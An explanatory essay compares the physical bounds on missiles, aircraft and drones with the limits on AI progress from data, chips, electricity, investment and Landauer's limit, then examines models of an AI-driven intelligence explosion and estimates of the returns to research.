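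The glider would reach the United States from Russia five minutes sooner than an ordinary ICBM on a high arc, according to a Union of Concerned Scientists estimate reported by Breaking Defense (2021). Critics of this modelling object that the HTV-2 never completed a full flight test and differs greatly from newer designs. Their objection could change the estimate of time saved, but drag would still slow the glider.

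### Aircraft

An aircraft takes its oxygen from the air and uses wings to stay up, so it gets far more distance from a kilogram of fuel than a rocket does. In level flight the engines only have to overcome drag, which equals the aircraft's weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, *L/D*. The weight falls as the fuel burns. Adding up the distance covered gives the Breguet range equation, which MIT OpenCourseWare derives for aircraft with constant speed and efficiency:

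*R = u × I × (L/D) × ln(starting mass / final mass)*

Here *u* is the flight speed and *I* is the engine's efficiency, measured as the number of seconds a quantity of fuel can produce thrust equal to its own weight.

An aircraft like an airliner might have a speed of 250 metres per second, an *I* of 6,000 seconds and an *L/D* of 18, which multiply to 27,000 kilometres. If it carries fuel equal to half its weight without fuel, it can fly about 10,900 kilometres (27,000 × ln 1.5). Doubling the fuel extends this to about 18,700 kilometres, only 71 per cent farther. The logarithm is the same as the rocket's, but it limits aircraft less because the number multiplying it is so large. Air forces can also refuel aircraft in flight, so the limit on range then depends on how many tanker aircraft they can afford.

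Speed is harder to increase because faster aircraft and missiles get much hotter. When air is brought to a stop against an aircraft's nose, its absolute temperature rises by a factor of roughly 1 + 0.2*M*², where *M* is the Mach number, the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. In the cold air at 20 kilometres' altitude, it reaches about 55 degrees Celsius at Mach 1.6 and 420 degrees at Mach 3.3. Ordinary aluminium alloys lose their strength well below the higher temperature. In the formula Tracy and Wright use for still higher speeds, the rate of heat flow into the leading edge is roughly proportional to the cube of the speed, so doubling the speed at the same altitude produces about eight times the heating. C4ISRNET's *Drag race* calls heating the fundamental challenge in designing hypersonic weapons, which fly through the atmosphere at more than Mach 5.

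In July 1976 an American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft, built largely of titanium to survive the heat, flew at about 3,530 kilometres an hour. Fifty years later, that is still the official speed record for a crewed jet. Faster flight is physically possible. The rocket-powered X-15 carried pilots to Mach 6.7 in the 1960s, according to Scientific American's *The Physics and Hype of Hypersonic Weapons*, though the strain on the human body helped keep such aircraft experimental. NASA's uncrewed X-43A later reached Mach 9.6, according to K-State Libraries' *Hypersonic Drone Missiles*.

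Air forces stopped seeking faster aircraft because extra speed no longer gave them enough advantage. Missiles could catch fast aircraft, and satellites could take reconnaissance photographs. The F-15 fighter of the 1970s could reach about Mach 2.5, while the newer F-35 reaches about Mach 1.6 and relies on stealth and sensors instead.

Cost has also limited aircraft. In the early 1980s Norman Augustine, an American aerospace executive, observed that the price of a fighter rose about fourfold every ten years. He projected that by 2054 the whole US defence budget would buy one aircraft, which the Air Force and Navy would share. The rule was partly a joke, and prices have risen more slowly. On Augustine's trend, a fighter that cost 20 million dollars in 1985 would have a successor costing about 5 billion in 2025, but the F-35A has sold for roughly 80 million. Still, governments that replace cheap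 aircraft with expensive ones usually end up with fewer aircraft.

### Drones

A battery weighs as much empty as full, so the range of an electric drone involves no logarithm. The battery's useful energy, divided by the drag, gives the distance:

*R = (energy per kg × efficiency × L/D × battery share of total mass) / g*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A small winged drone can fly about 206 kilometres if its battery makes up 40 per cent of its mass and stores 200 watt-hours (720,000 joules) per kilogram, 70 per cent of that energy becomes useful work, and its *L/D* is 10. Even an impossible drone made entirely of battery would fly only 514 kilometres.

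Small rotor drones have a much shorter range because they use a lot of power just to stay in the air. If a loaded quadcopter has the equivalent of an *L/D* of 2, an efficiency of 60 per cent and a battery that makes up 30 per cent of its mass, it can fly about 26 kilometres one way. These values are assumed, but the result is close to the depth drones have reached at the front in Ukraine. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said that drones had created a strike zone up to 20 kilometres deep and that the next goal was 100 kilometres, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Мільйони дронів за рік* (2026). Radio links and jamming also limit the depth.

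Liquid fuel avoids the battery's limit. Petrol stores about 12,000 watt-hours per kilogram, so even an engine that wastes four-fifths of that energy gets about 17 times as much work from a kilogram of fuel as the winged drone in the example gets from a kilogram of battery. Ukrainian long-range drones have hit targets more than 2,000 kilometres inside Russia, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*.

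The greatest growth has been in numbers. Ukraine's main strike weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into its target using its camera feed. According to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026), the country's security council says FPV drones reached the front in 2023 because artillery shells were scarce, and that they now cause about 60 per cent of Russian losses. The shell shortage thus pushed the army towards a substitute it could make in bulk.

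It is unclear exactly how many drones Ukraine makes, because officials quote plans, capacity and output side by side. The state first planned to make one million a year. President Zelensky now says the country produces ten million and will reach twenty million, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones*. Independent analysts give lower figures, about four million in 2025 and five to six million in 2026. The government has a reason to favour high numbers, since it is asking allies to pay for the factories, but its procurement records also show rapid growth. In October 2026 the defence ministry said that deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, as reported in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). On any of these figures, output has grown several times over in about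 three years.

Prices are low enough to make this possible. For 2025 the defence ministry planned to order 4.5 million FPV drones and to spend over 110 billion hryvnia on drones of all kinds, according to Novyny.LIVE's *110 миллиардов на дроны*. If all the money had gone on FPVs, each would have cost about 24,000 hryvnia, just under 600 dollars. At that price, one F-35A costs as much as roughly 140,000 drones.

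Money, components and factory space limit these numbers, and more funding can ease all three limits. The number of targets also matters, and the enemy can change it. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, says in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) that Russian assault groups once numbered dozens of men but now often consist of only a few. Each drone that gets through therefore has fewer people to hit.

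### Guidance kept improving

While speed and range levelled off, weapons became much more accurate. The first American ICBMs, around 1960, typically missed by more than a kilometre. The Peacekeeper missile of 1986 took just as long to reach its target but missed by roughly 100 metres. By the cube-root law, making a missile ten times more accurate is as effective against a silo as increasing its yield a thousandfold. Putin also claimed that the Sarmat doubles accuracy. If so, that matters more against silos than its 35,000-kilometre range.

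Computing accounts for only part of these gains. Much of the improvement in missiles came from precisely made gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure a missile's motion. Some came from warheads that can steer after re-entering the atmosphere, a technology that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* dates to the 1960s.

In drones, computing plays a larger part. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists systems that armies have already deployed, including Ukraine's Saker Scout quadcopter and Russia's Lancet, a drone that reportedly uses AI to pick out targets before crashing into them. Shield AI's Hivemind software coordinates groups of drones. Software can also change faster than an airframe. Ukrainian manufacturers will need rapid upgrades against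 jamming, better-protected radio links and closer integration with reconnaissance and guidance, according to a report by the Ukrainian outlet Delo.ua that Novyny.LIVE summarises.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues stress that AI guidance software is brittle, meaning that its performance drops sharply in conditions unlike those it was trained on. A targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and the operators may not notice until it fails in combat. More computing power alone does not fix this if nobody has collected data or tested the weapon where it will be used.

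### Are conventional weapons bounded?

Airframe performance is mostly bounded, but the limits differ between machines. Gravity limits the speed of ballistic missiles, and the size of the Earth limits how much range is useful. Heating makes fast flight difficult, but aircraft speeds stopped rising because of cost and a lack of need, long before they reached physical limits. Battery chemistry limits the range of small electric drones, and money limits how many an army can have.

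A whole weapon system is harder to call bounded than its airframe, because it can improve even if the airframe doesn't. But the gains from better aim are limited. Suppose, for example, that one drone in five hits its target. Perfect guidance would make every drone hit, which would be only as good as having five times as many drones. An army whose drones already hit four times in five would get only a quarter more hits. Better accuracy also stops helping missiles once they usually land close enough for the warhead to destroy the target.

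Autonomy may matter more because it reduces the number of pilots needed. An FPV drone normally needs one person to fly it, and it often loses its radio link near the target. Software that finishes the attack on its own gets around jamming, and software that coordinates many drones lets one person direct a group. An army short of pilots could then use far more of the drones it can build, though battery life would still limit how long each one could fly.

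The premise that weapons are bounded and AI is not therefore compares two things that are increasingly combined. Progress in AI would make drones more effective even if batteries and engines never improved. How much more effective depends on how many targets there are to find and how quickly the other side adapts, and the rocket equation and the battery formula include neither factor.

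## What physical limits does AI have?

AI models run on chips that somebody has to manufacture, power, cool and pay for. Those inputs already constrain developers, and the fastest-growing ones cannot keep growing at their current pace for much more than another decade. Physics also limits how much calculation a given amount of energy can do, but present chips are very far from that limit. The equations for missiles, aircraft and drones don't apply to AI, because a computer program has no weight to lift and no surface to heat.

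### What more compute buys

Developers want so much compute because of scaling laws, which are measured relations between a model's prediction error and its size, training data and training compute. A language model's error, or loss, measures how far its predictions were from the text's real continuation, as Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* explains.

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that the error fell as a small power of the compute:

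*error ∝ compute^(−0.05)*

Under this law, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11 per cent. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million. The exact formula has since been replaced. In 2022 a team at Google's DeepMind laboratory found that developers had been using too little text for the size of their models. Later formulas also include a minimum error, because even a perfect predictor could not know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. Each further reduction in error still takes far more compute than the one before.

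Models have improved greatly, although this law alone suggests that more spending should achieve little. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the rise in effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the gains from better software, at roughly a thousandfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the 2020 exponent applied to effective compute, both steps together would only have halved the error. But GPT-2 often failed to keep a story coherent for a page, while GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam.

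Small reductions in error matter because the error is an average over all words, and most words are easy to predict. Suppose 2 per cent of the words in a text depend on working something out, such as the total at the bottom of a bill. One model gives the correct word in these cases a probability of 0.7 per cent, and its successor gives it 37 per cent. The error on these words falls from 5 to 1 in the units researchers use. If the error on all other words stays at 1, the average falls from 1.08 to 1.00. This 7 per cent reduction would take about five times the compute under the 2020 law, but it makes the model over fifty times likelier to get the total right.

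Long tasks magnify small gains in the same way. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake about 8 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed about 61 per cent of the time. We therefore can't tell from a smooth error curve when a model will be able to do a particular job.

### Text runs short

Models read text as tokens, each a word or part of one. The DeepMind team found that training on about 20 tokens per weight made the best use of compute. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that the best ratio has since risen and might reach 240 for designs that use only a small part of their weights at a time. At that ratio, a model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens to make the best use of its compute. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, including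 a great deal of low-quality text.

The largest training run of known size, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. If the forum post is right, a run only eight times larger would reach the shortage. The post's ratio is an extrapolation, but an Epoch AI estimate cited by Longterm Wiki also suggests a shortage, with developers likely to use up the roughly 300 trillion existing tokens of high-quality text between 2026 and 2032.

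Developers have partly got around this limit with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a test, and training adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. This requires compute and checkable problems rather than more human writing. It is harder to apply to questions such as whether a policy is wise, because no program can reliably score the answers.

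Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, combine this training with longer running time. They write out many intermediate steps before answering, so a user can get a better answer by paying for more compute per question. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score on an index combining many tests has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

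The 2020 scaling law relates compute to errors in predicting text, so it covers neither method. Returns to compute still seem to diminish, since the index has risen in a straight line while training compute has multiplied each year. However, equal gains on such an index may not be equal gains in ability.

### Chips and memory

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly ten-thousandfold in all. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales only if leading developers take a growing share of the chips or train for longer.

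Leading AI developers still have some room to increase their share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. In its simple example, two developers together start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Within five years they hold about 80 per cent, and after that they can grow hardly any faster than the industry that supplies them.

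Training runs have less room to keep getting longer. The length of frontier runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027 and sees economic reasons not to extend them further.

Chip production depends on very few companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the chips with data.

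The main bottleneck in AI chip production has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces the first shortage, in late 2024 and early 2025, to packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the bottleneck. By May 2026 all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to continue through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

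Processors have been easier to get. In 2024 and 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced processor wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips. They could therefore get more by outbidding phone makers. Epoch AI expects this slack to shrink as newer AI chips move to the same production lines as other advanced products.

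These limits apply to inputs, and investment can raise them, as American spending did for fissile material in the 1950s. The shortage of chip packaging took about a year to ease, and a new chip factory takes several years to build.

Better chips also help, but some sources of improvement are running out. Computing power per dollar has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Part of the longer-term gain came from using less precise numbers, since a chip can handle roughly twice as many when each is half as long. AI developers have gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. According to Asterisk, Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, has stalled or will soon reach physical limits, depending on the measure.

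### Electricity

An AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. In November 2026 the largest AI site by power was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. It could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 in Tennessee had slightly less power but more computing capacity, equal to about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

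Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The power required grows more slowly because the amount of calculation newer chips do per watt rises by roughly 30 to 40 per cent a year.

AI still uses a small share of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres, not only those running AI, used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. That was about 1.7 per cent of world consumption, which was 28,600 terawatt-hours according to Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 per cent of the total.

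Exponential growth can quickly turn a small share into an impossible one. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which the largest site starts at one gigawatt and its power doubles every year.

| Years from start | Power of largest site (GW) | Compare with average electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | San Diego: 0.8 GW |
| 6 | 64 | All data centres in 2025: 55 GW |
| 9 | 512 | United States: about 480 GW |
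| 12 | 4,096 | World in 2025: about 3,300 GW |

A single site will not use as much electricity as the United States, so growth in the largest site's power use must slow within nine years, and probably well before. The largest project that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. That implies a doubling time of about 16 months, so the slowdown may already have begun. Developers can also divide one training run among several sites, so the largest site does not limit the size of the largest model.

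The IEA also projects slower growth. According to Enlit, a trade publication, it projects that electricity use at AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25 per cent a year, after rising 50 per cent in 2025. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people are using AI more and for more demanding tasks.

In the short run, developers have more trouble getting enough power to a particular place on time. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes tightening bottlenecks and a rush to find ways around them. If the grid cannot supply a data centre, its chips sit idle in warehouses. A very large data centre usually takes one to three years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, although xAI completed its first Colossus site in 122 days.

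### Money

Five large technology companies invested over 400 billion dollars in 2025, mostly in data centres, and the IEA expected a further 75 per cent rise in 2026. That is more than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas (Kauf 2026, *Key questions on energy and AI*). Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

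Epoch AI expects total AI investment to approach an annual rate of a trillion dollars in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. This investment already takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. Once the top developers have absorbed most of the world's AI compute, quadrupling their compute each year would require total investment to more than double annually, even with better chips. After seven doublings from 1 per cent, investment would exceed today's entire world output. Epoch AI therefore thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

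Slower growth in spending would not stop progress. With a constant budget, developers would still add chips every year, the chips would improve, and researchers could look for software that does more with the same compute. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly. Its earlier analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, examined power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the delay while signals travel between chips). It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times the largest run of known size, would probably be feasible by 2030.

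### How much calculation physics allows

Investment can relieve shortages of chips and power, but no budget can change the minimum energy of computation. An ordinary chip destroys information as it works, since two numbers go into a multiplication and only one comes out. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit takes at least

*E = kT ln 2*

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can pay for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

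Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts the minimum energy needed to erase a bit into a limit for AI by assuming that each operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. Eight are lost when two numbers are combined into one, and the others allow for intermediate steps. The resulting limit is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Today's chips achieve about 10^13, so their efficiency could improve roughly three-million-fold, or by 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), before reaching it. The best thermonuclear warheads, by contrast, reached about an eighth of the energy per kilogram that complete fusion would release.

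Ten erasures is a generous assumption, because ordinary multiplying circuits discard many intermediate results. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the gap would be 4.5 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure Forethought uses, that present chip technology has room for only a further 200-fold improvement, which would leave it far short of Landauer's limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go below that limit, but nobody has yet made it competitive with ordinary chips.

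Davidson and colleagues combine the room for better chips with the room for more chips and better software, all measured in effective compute.

| Source of growth | Estimated room (orders of magnitude) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | comparison with human learning |
| Better chips | about 2 with present technology, 6 in all | Landauer's limit |
| More chips | about 5 on Earth, a further 9 in space | available solar energy |

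Using only energy captured on Earth, AI's effective compute could grow by about 23 orders of magnitude. At the estimated recent pace of about tenfold a year, it would reach that limit in 23 years. If each thousandfold increase kept producing a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, there would be room for seven or eight more such jumps. These estimates, which Forethought calls a rough research note, leave out regulation and diminishing returns, either of which could slow progress much earlier.

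The software figure is the least certain. It starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP and assumes that the first AI to match a top human would need 10^29, a gap of five orders of magnitude. Another four to ten come from the ways a computer might learn better than a brain, which sees limited data, spends little time on focused study and had to evolve under biological constraints. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. But if AI reached human level with the compute of the largest training run of known size, the first gap would be 2.7 orders instead of five, and the midpoint would fall to about 10. The less compute AI needs to reach human level, the less room is left for software to improve.

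The estimate for chip production starts from AI chips using 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined increase of more than five orders of magnitude. That much solar power would require covering a large part of the planet with panels. Some of the hundredfold rise may already have happened. AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, according to Epoch AI, and even 20 gigawatts in constant use would be 0.6 per cent of world electricity.

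These corrections remove a few of the 23 orders of magnitude. AI performance therefore has a limit, but it is so far away that the shortages of the next decade will matter much more.

### Copying a model and running it

Copying a finished model is easy because the model is a large file. For example, a model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary disk, and a fast connection can send it across the world in hours.

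To run the model, its owner has to hold those weights in fast memory. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of it, so each running copy needs at least seven chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece. If every chip and its share of the server drew two kilowatts, a one-gigawatt site could power 500,000 chips and run about 70,000 copies. Each copy can handle many conversations at once, but beyond some point extra users slow it down, and avoiding that takes more copies. Someone who stole the weights would avoid the cost of training but could run only as many copies as their own chips allowed.

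The amount of work that copies of an AI can do depends on the chips' arithmetic speed, their memory, and the communication between them. Using an index that counts all three, Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

Training and running AI models compete for the same chips, but a training run frees its chips when it ends. The developer can then use them to run thousands of copies of the new model almost immediately. If the model is good enough to do research, Davidson and colleagues liken the extra copies to extra researchers, and the developer could assign them to improving AI.

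## Can AI speed up its own development without limit?

If copies of a model can do AI research, they can help build a better model, whose copies can do the research faster. In growth theory, this loop can accelerate for a while, but no version of the theory implies that it would continue forever in practice. The loop accelerates only if each round of research yields more than enough progress to offset the greater difficulty of the next, and estimates differ on whether this condition holds.

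### Good's argument

I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted by Davidson and colleagues).

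The early steps of Good's argument are sound, but the word "unquestionably" is not justified. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, that successor designs one that is 5 per cent better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, yet none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues make the same point about Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). An explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop depends on something that AI cannot speed up.

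### Three loops with different delays

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could improve AI. AI could write better software, which covers algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. It could do the research and design work of chip companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Or robots could mine the materials for chips, build the factories and run them.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Odds of acceleration |
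|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model | about 50% |
| Software and chip design | many months to bring a design into factories and produce a stock of chips | about 75% |
| Software, chip design and chip production | years to build new factories | about 90% |

The writers set the odds by their own judgement, assuming that AI already does all the work in the loop and leaving out regulation and war.

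The slower loops, chip research and chip production, are more likely to accelerate because their returns look stronger. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of spending on chip research has brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots' design makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials run short. The software loop will probably start first, because it needs no factories and AI companies hold all the data on their own work, but its acceleration is the least certain. If it turns out to be too weak, AI progress could still speed up through chips and factories, but over years, which would give rivals and governments more time to react.

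### The condition for acceleration

Economists describe research with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's work in 1995. For AI software it reads

*dA/dt = k E^λ A^(1−β)*

Here *A* is software efficiency, *E* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, and if it is lower they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

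*growth rate = k E^λ A^(−β)*

With a fixed number of human researchers, *E* stays the same while *A* rises, so growth slows down. Companies have avoided this by hiring.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies, so research effort doubles too. *E* is then proportional to *A*, and after absorbing the constants into *k* we get

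*growth rate = k A^(λ−β)*

Progress accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β* and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually call the ratio *λ/β* the returns to research, *r*, so the threshold is *r* = 1.

When software efficiency grows steadily, *λ* times the growth rate of research effort must equal *β* times the growth rate of efficiency, so *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. This makes it possible to estimate *r* from the years when people did the research. A self-sustaining loop needs an *r* of at least one, because each doubling of research input has to come from a doubling of efficiency.

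The following table is an illustration. It assumes that *λ* is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes four months in every case.

| Doublings of software efficiency | Months at *r* = 0.7 | Months at a constant pace | Months at *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 | 20 | 17 |
| 10 | 101 | 40 | 30 |
| 20 | 704 | 80 | 45 |

At *r* = 1.2, *β* is 0.5, so each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1 and the next doubling takes about 93 per cent as long. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes about 20 per cent longer than the last. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand, which is as large as the rise in effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The loop with *r* = 0.7 takes more than eight years to complete ten doublings. With a return below 1, progress slows but never stops.

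A loop with diminishing returns can also produce a burst of fast progress if it starts fast enough. If automating the research cut the first doubling from four months to one, ten doublings at *r* = 0.7 would take about 25 months, compared with 40 months at the old constant pace. Davidson and Houlden therefore include the initial speed-up as a separate quantity in their model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, along with *r*, how far software is from its limits, and the diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel.

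The initial speed-up could be large because there could be so many automated researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates that OpenAI alone could generate about ten trillion tokens a day. Models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day, so ten trillion would equal the work of about 20 million researchers. The estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction and assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than current models, which may be optimistic.

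### What sets the pace

The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between *λ* and *β* determines how sharply. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's pace then takes five weeks.

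A *λ* of 1.40 is strange, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make discoveries come 2.6 times as fast, whereas researchers normally get in each other's way. If *r* stayed at about 1.39 but *λ* were 0.6, each doubling would take about 89 per cent as long as the last. Progress would take about three years to become ten times faster, and software efficiency would have to rise about a millionfold on the way, compared with a few hundredfold in the first calculation. Both cases satisfy the condition for an intelligence explosion, but a government would have twice as long to respond in the second.

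Long training runs could slow progress further. In the table's case with *r* = 1.2, every doubling from the sixth onward takes less than three months, about the time needed to train a frontier model. Developers can avoid part of this delay by improving a model they have already trained, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these methods can reduce the delay.

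### Why acceleration has to end

For the table's case of *r* = 1.2, the formula reaches infinity within 60 months, so it must break down before then. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because AI will reach computational and physical limits. They also point out that researchers have mostly tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year. Some problems have to be solved in order, so extra researchers cannot start the second step before someone finishes the first.

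Software progress is limited partly because researchers can make some gains only once. For example, they have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on. Similarly, a routine that runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

Progress can also stall when AI improves one part of a system and not another. Suppose that training a model has two steps that use equal compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. Total compute falls by almost half, and further work on the improved step saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of training than with others, so they think progress will probably come in "growth spurts". The condition for acceleration can be met during a spurt and no longer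 be met when it ends.

Davidson and colleagues estimate in their summary that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude, slightly above the midpoint of 12 in their detailed estimate. That is about 43 doublings. With *r* constant at 1.2, the loop would complete them in about 57 months. But *r* would fall as the easy improvements ran out, so the last doublings would take much longer than the formula predicts. A higher *r* would bring software to its limit sooner without raising that limit.

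### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published results. They include Epoch AI's work on chess programs, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, and later estimates for image recognition and language models by Ho and Parker Whitfill. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives only a range for *r*.

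| Field or basis | Source | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Image recognition, adjusted | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields | Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 |
| Mainly the cost of running models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

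Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, but most of the ranges include values well below it. Only the ranges for language models and from Eth and Davidson exclude returns below 1. The data therefore make acceleration plausible, but the same table could also support the view that it is slightly less likely than not.

Researchers also have poor measures of research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted the authors who had published in each field. That count leaves out contributors from neighbouring fields if the field is defined too narrowly, and includes people whose work did not contribute if it is defined too widely. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates of *r* ignore improvements made after the main training run, so the true value would be higher than estimated.

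The rate of software progress, the other half of the ratio, is no better known. According to Tadepalli, a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Another study found that, after removing the effect of better chips, the price of running models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for progress across the whole process of making a model, including the work done after the main training run.

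These differences greatly affect *r*. Tadepalli combines four estimates into a rate of efficiency progress of about 2.5-fold a year, compares it with staff growth at the leading companies of about 2.4-fold a year, and gets an *r* of 1.07. With tenfold progress a year, the same calculation would give 2.7. The lowest of the four estimates alone would give about 0.1. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

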